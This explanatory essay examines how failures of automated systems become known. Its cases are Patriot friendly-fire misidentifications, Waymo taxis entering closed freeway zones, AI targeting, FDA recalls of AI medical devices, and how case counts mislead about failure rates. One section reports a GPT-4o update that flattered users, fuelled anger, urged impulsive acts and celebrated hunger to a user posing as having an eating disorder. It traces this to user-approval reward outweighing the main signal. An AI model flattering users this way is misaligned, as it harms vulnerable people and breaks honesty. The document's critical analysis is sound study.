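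The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and that crews had learned to trust the software. But the 30 days of major combat included nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, more than 4,500 flights for each missile. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The Patriots destroyed all nine missiles, so they would have scored very well on a test that included only missiles.

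The board noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, later wrote that operational tests had also revealed the misclassification problem. The army therefore had test results showing both weaknesses, but it still sent the system into airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

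### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the chatbot's goal as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". A tester would struggle to derive a pass mark from that goal. OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour already contained a more precise rule against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts.

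The updated model clearly broke this rule. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example in which a person who pretended to have an eating disorder received replies that celebrated hunger. Users complained publicly, and on April 28 the company began to restore an earlier version.

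OpenAI had tested the update before release with its usual evaluations, with human experts and with a small group of users. None of the numerical results indicated a problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it had told the expert testers to look at tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* reports that some of them nevertheless said the model "felt slightly off". The company gave more weight to the positive scores and released the update.

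The cause lay partly in how OpenAI had trained the model. The Decoder reports that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had previously kept flattery in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one 0.6, but users approve of the honest reply 50% of the time and of the flattering one 90%. If training gives user approval a weight of w and the main signal the rest, the flattering reply wins when

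0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which means w > 1/3. Below that weight the training favours honesty, and slightly above it the same training favours flattery.

A trial that measures whether users like the new version cannot catch this fault, because user approval caused it. The flattering model would win such a trial by 90% to 50%. The experts' unease was valuable because it did not come from user approval. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and has added an early testing phase for volunteers.

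The failure also shows that a short staged release can miss delayed harm. One flattering reply seems pleasant, and the harm appears later, when somebody acts on the advice or comes to depend on the chatbot. The relief agency would face the same problem if planners rated its chat assistant at the end of each conversation, hours before any truck reached the river.

### Driverless taxis in a closed construction zone

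Waymo's cars are meant to carry passengers within a mapped area with nobody at the wheel. The company extended that purpose to freeways in stages, starting driverless freeway rides for its employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and opening them to the public in three regions in November 2025.

A year later, several Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway that was closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026, and the company suspended freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its taxis continued to run on city streets.

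Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers does not count a car that enters a closed road and hits nothing, even if it endangered the workers there. To monitor this hazard, Waymo would need to count the closures its cars encountered and how many they entered. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. Simulation can supply many of these encounters, but only with the kinds of closure that engineers have thought to simulate.

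The car that tried to pass the patrol cars had apparently detected them, since it steered around them, but had treated them as obstacles instead of as an order to stop. Testing whether the software recognises police cars would not reveal this mistake, so a tester would have to check how the car responds to them.

The earlier suspension was the most obvious warning. If it had the same cause, either Waymo's remedy did not work or its tests of the remedy were too narrow. If the cause was different, the second suspension is evidence that freeways are difficult for the software in more than one way. In either case, closures like this one belong in the tests that Waymo repeats before every release.

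### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

Officials say Maven helped to strike 13,000 targets in the 2026 Iran campaign. As of early December, there appears to be no public official finding on whether AI contributed to hitting a wrong target, and the absence of one doesn't show whether it did.

The question is also hard for outsiders to answer. A bomb may hit the wrong building because of an old map, an analyst's mistake, a misclassified photograph or a faulty guidance system, and the damage looks much the same in each case. An investigator would need the image used to identify the target, the date of that image, the model's version and score, and a record of what the human reviewer saw and for how long. If the software did not save this information at the time, it cannot be reconstructed later.

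### How failures become known

Civilian failures are often seen by people who have no obligation to the operator. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some of them posted its strangest replies within days. Police officers were standing on the freeway when a Waymo tried to pass them. Such publicity is best at exposing failures that look odd to an ordinary person.

Medicine relies more on formal reports. Device makers and hospitals must report certain harmful events to the FDA, and doctors may report them voluntarily. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched these reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. By August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of the devices. A recall can mean correcting the software as well as removing a product from use. Half of these recalls came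 more than 458 days after approval.

Makers had recalled 21 (27%) of the 77 devices with a matching report or notice, compared with 22 (under 3%) of the 826 without one. A report or notice is therefore a strong sign of trouble, although some notices may announce the same correction as the recall. But about half of the recalled devices had no matching report or notice, so a hospital that watched only these databases would have had no warning about them. Ren and colleagues searched by maker and device name and may have missed some reports.

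The most common problem among the recalled devices was use that differed from what the maker expected, which affected 12 devices. Software faults affected 11 and unexpected outputs 10. The numbers are small, and a device could have several problems, but they suggest that how people use a system deserves as much attention as the algorithm. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical device was 4.9% without such a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

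An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports of harmful events for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. Either the AI devices are safer or people notice their failures less often. A stopped infusion pump is easy to notice, but when software misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too and report nothing. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, it is unclear how well the FDA's database captures problems specific to AI.

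Armed forces control most of the evidence about their own failures. They hold the logs, restrict access to the site and decide what to declassify. The Patriot accidents became public because two aircraft and three airmen were missing, and one of the aircraft belonged to an ally with its own board of inquiry. Even so, Britain took 14 months to publish its findings, and the Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its work. Journalists had to establish the truth about the Kabul strike. If a targeting system lists a harmless warehouse and nobody outside the army knows what the building was, there may be no missing person, ally or journalist to prompt an inquiry.

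Military units should share information more easily than they do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Defense Department and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases so that other offices could use them, and all four agreed. Without this, an air force unit could buy the same unsuitable model that a navy unit had just returned.

### Why cases reveal mechanisms but not rates

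A single well-investigated failure can prove that a mechanism of failure exists. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, showed that developers cannot assume popular replies are good. But estimating a failure rate also requires counting the occasions when nothing went wrong, which investigators rarely do.

Even when the counts are accurate, the accident rate depends on what the accidents are divided by. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, which is the risk that matters to a pilot before take-off. They also shot down nine enemy missiles, so two of the 11 objects they destroyed, or 18%, were friendly, which is the figure a crew would want to know before firing. Both rates are correct, but because they are based on only two accidents, they are very uncertain estimates of what would happen in another war.

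Publicity also distorts comparisons between systems. The number of public failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, the chance that somebody notices a failure, and the chance that a noticed failure is made public. In the following invented example, the military system fails five times as often as the civilian one but produces a third as many public failures.

| | Civilian system | Military system |
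|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True failure rate | 1% | 5% |
| Failures | 10 | 50 |
| Share that somebody notices | 80% | 40% |
| Share of noticed failures that become public | 75% | 10% |
| Public failures | 6 | 2 |

Investigators study launches that failed, but people may have had similar doubts about many that went well. The Patriot exercises and OpenAI's uneasy testers therefore don't show that organisations should stop whenever somebody has doubts. Suppose one update in 20 is seriously bad, and experts feel uneasy about every bad one and a fifth of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 21% chance of being bad, which is enough to justify another week of testing but not to cancel the release. A developer can estimate its own figure only by recording the experts' doubts before every release, including those that turn out well.
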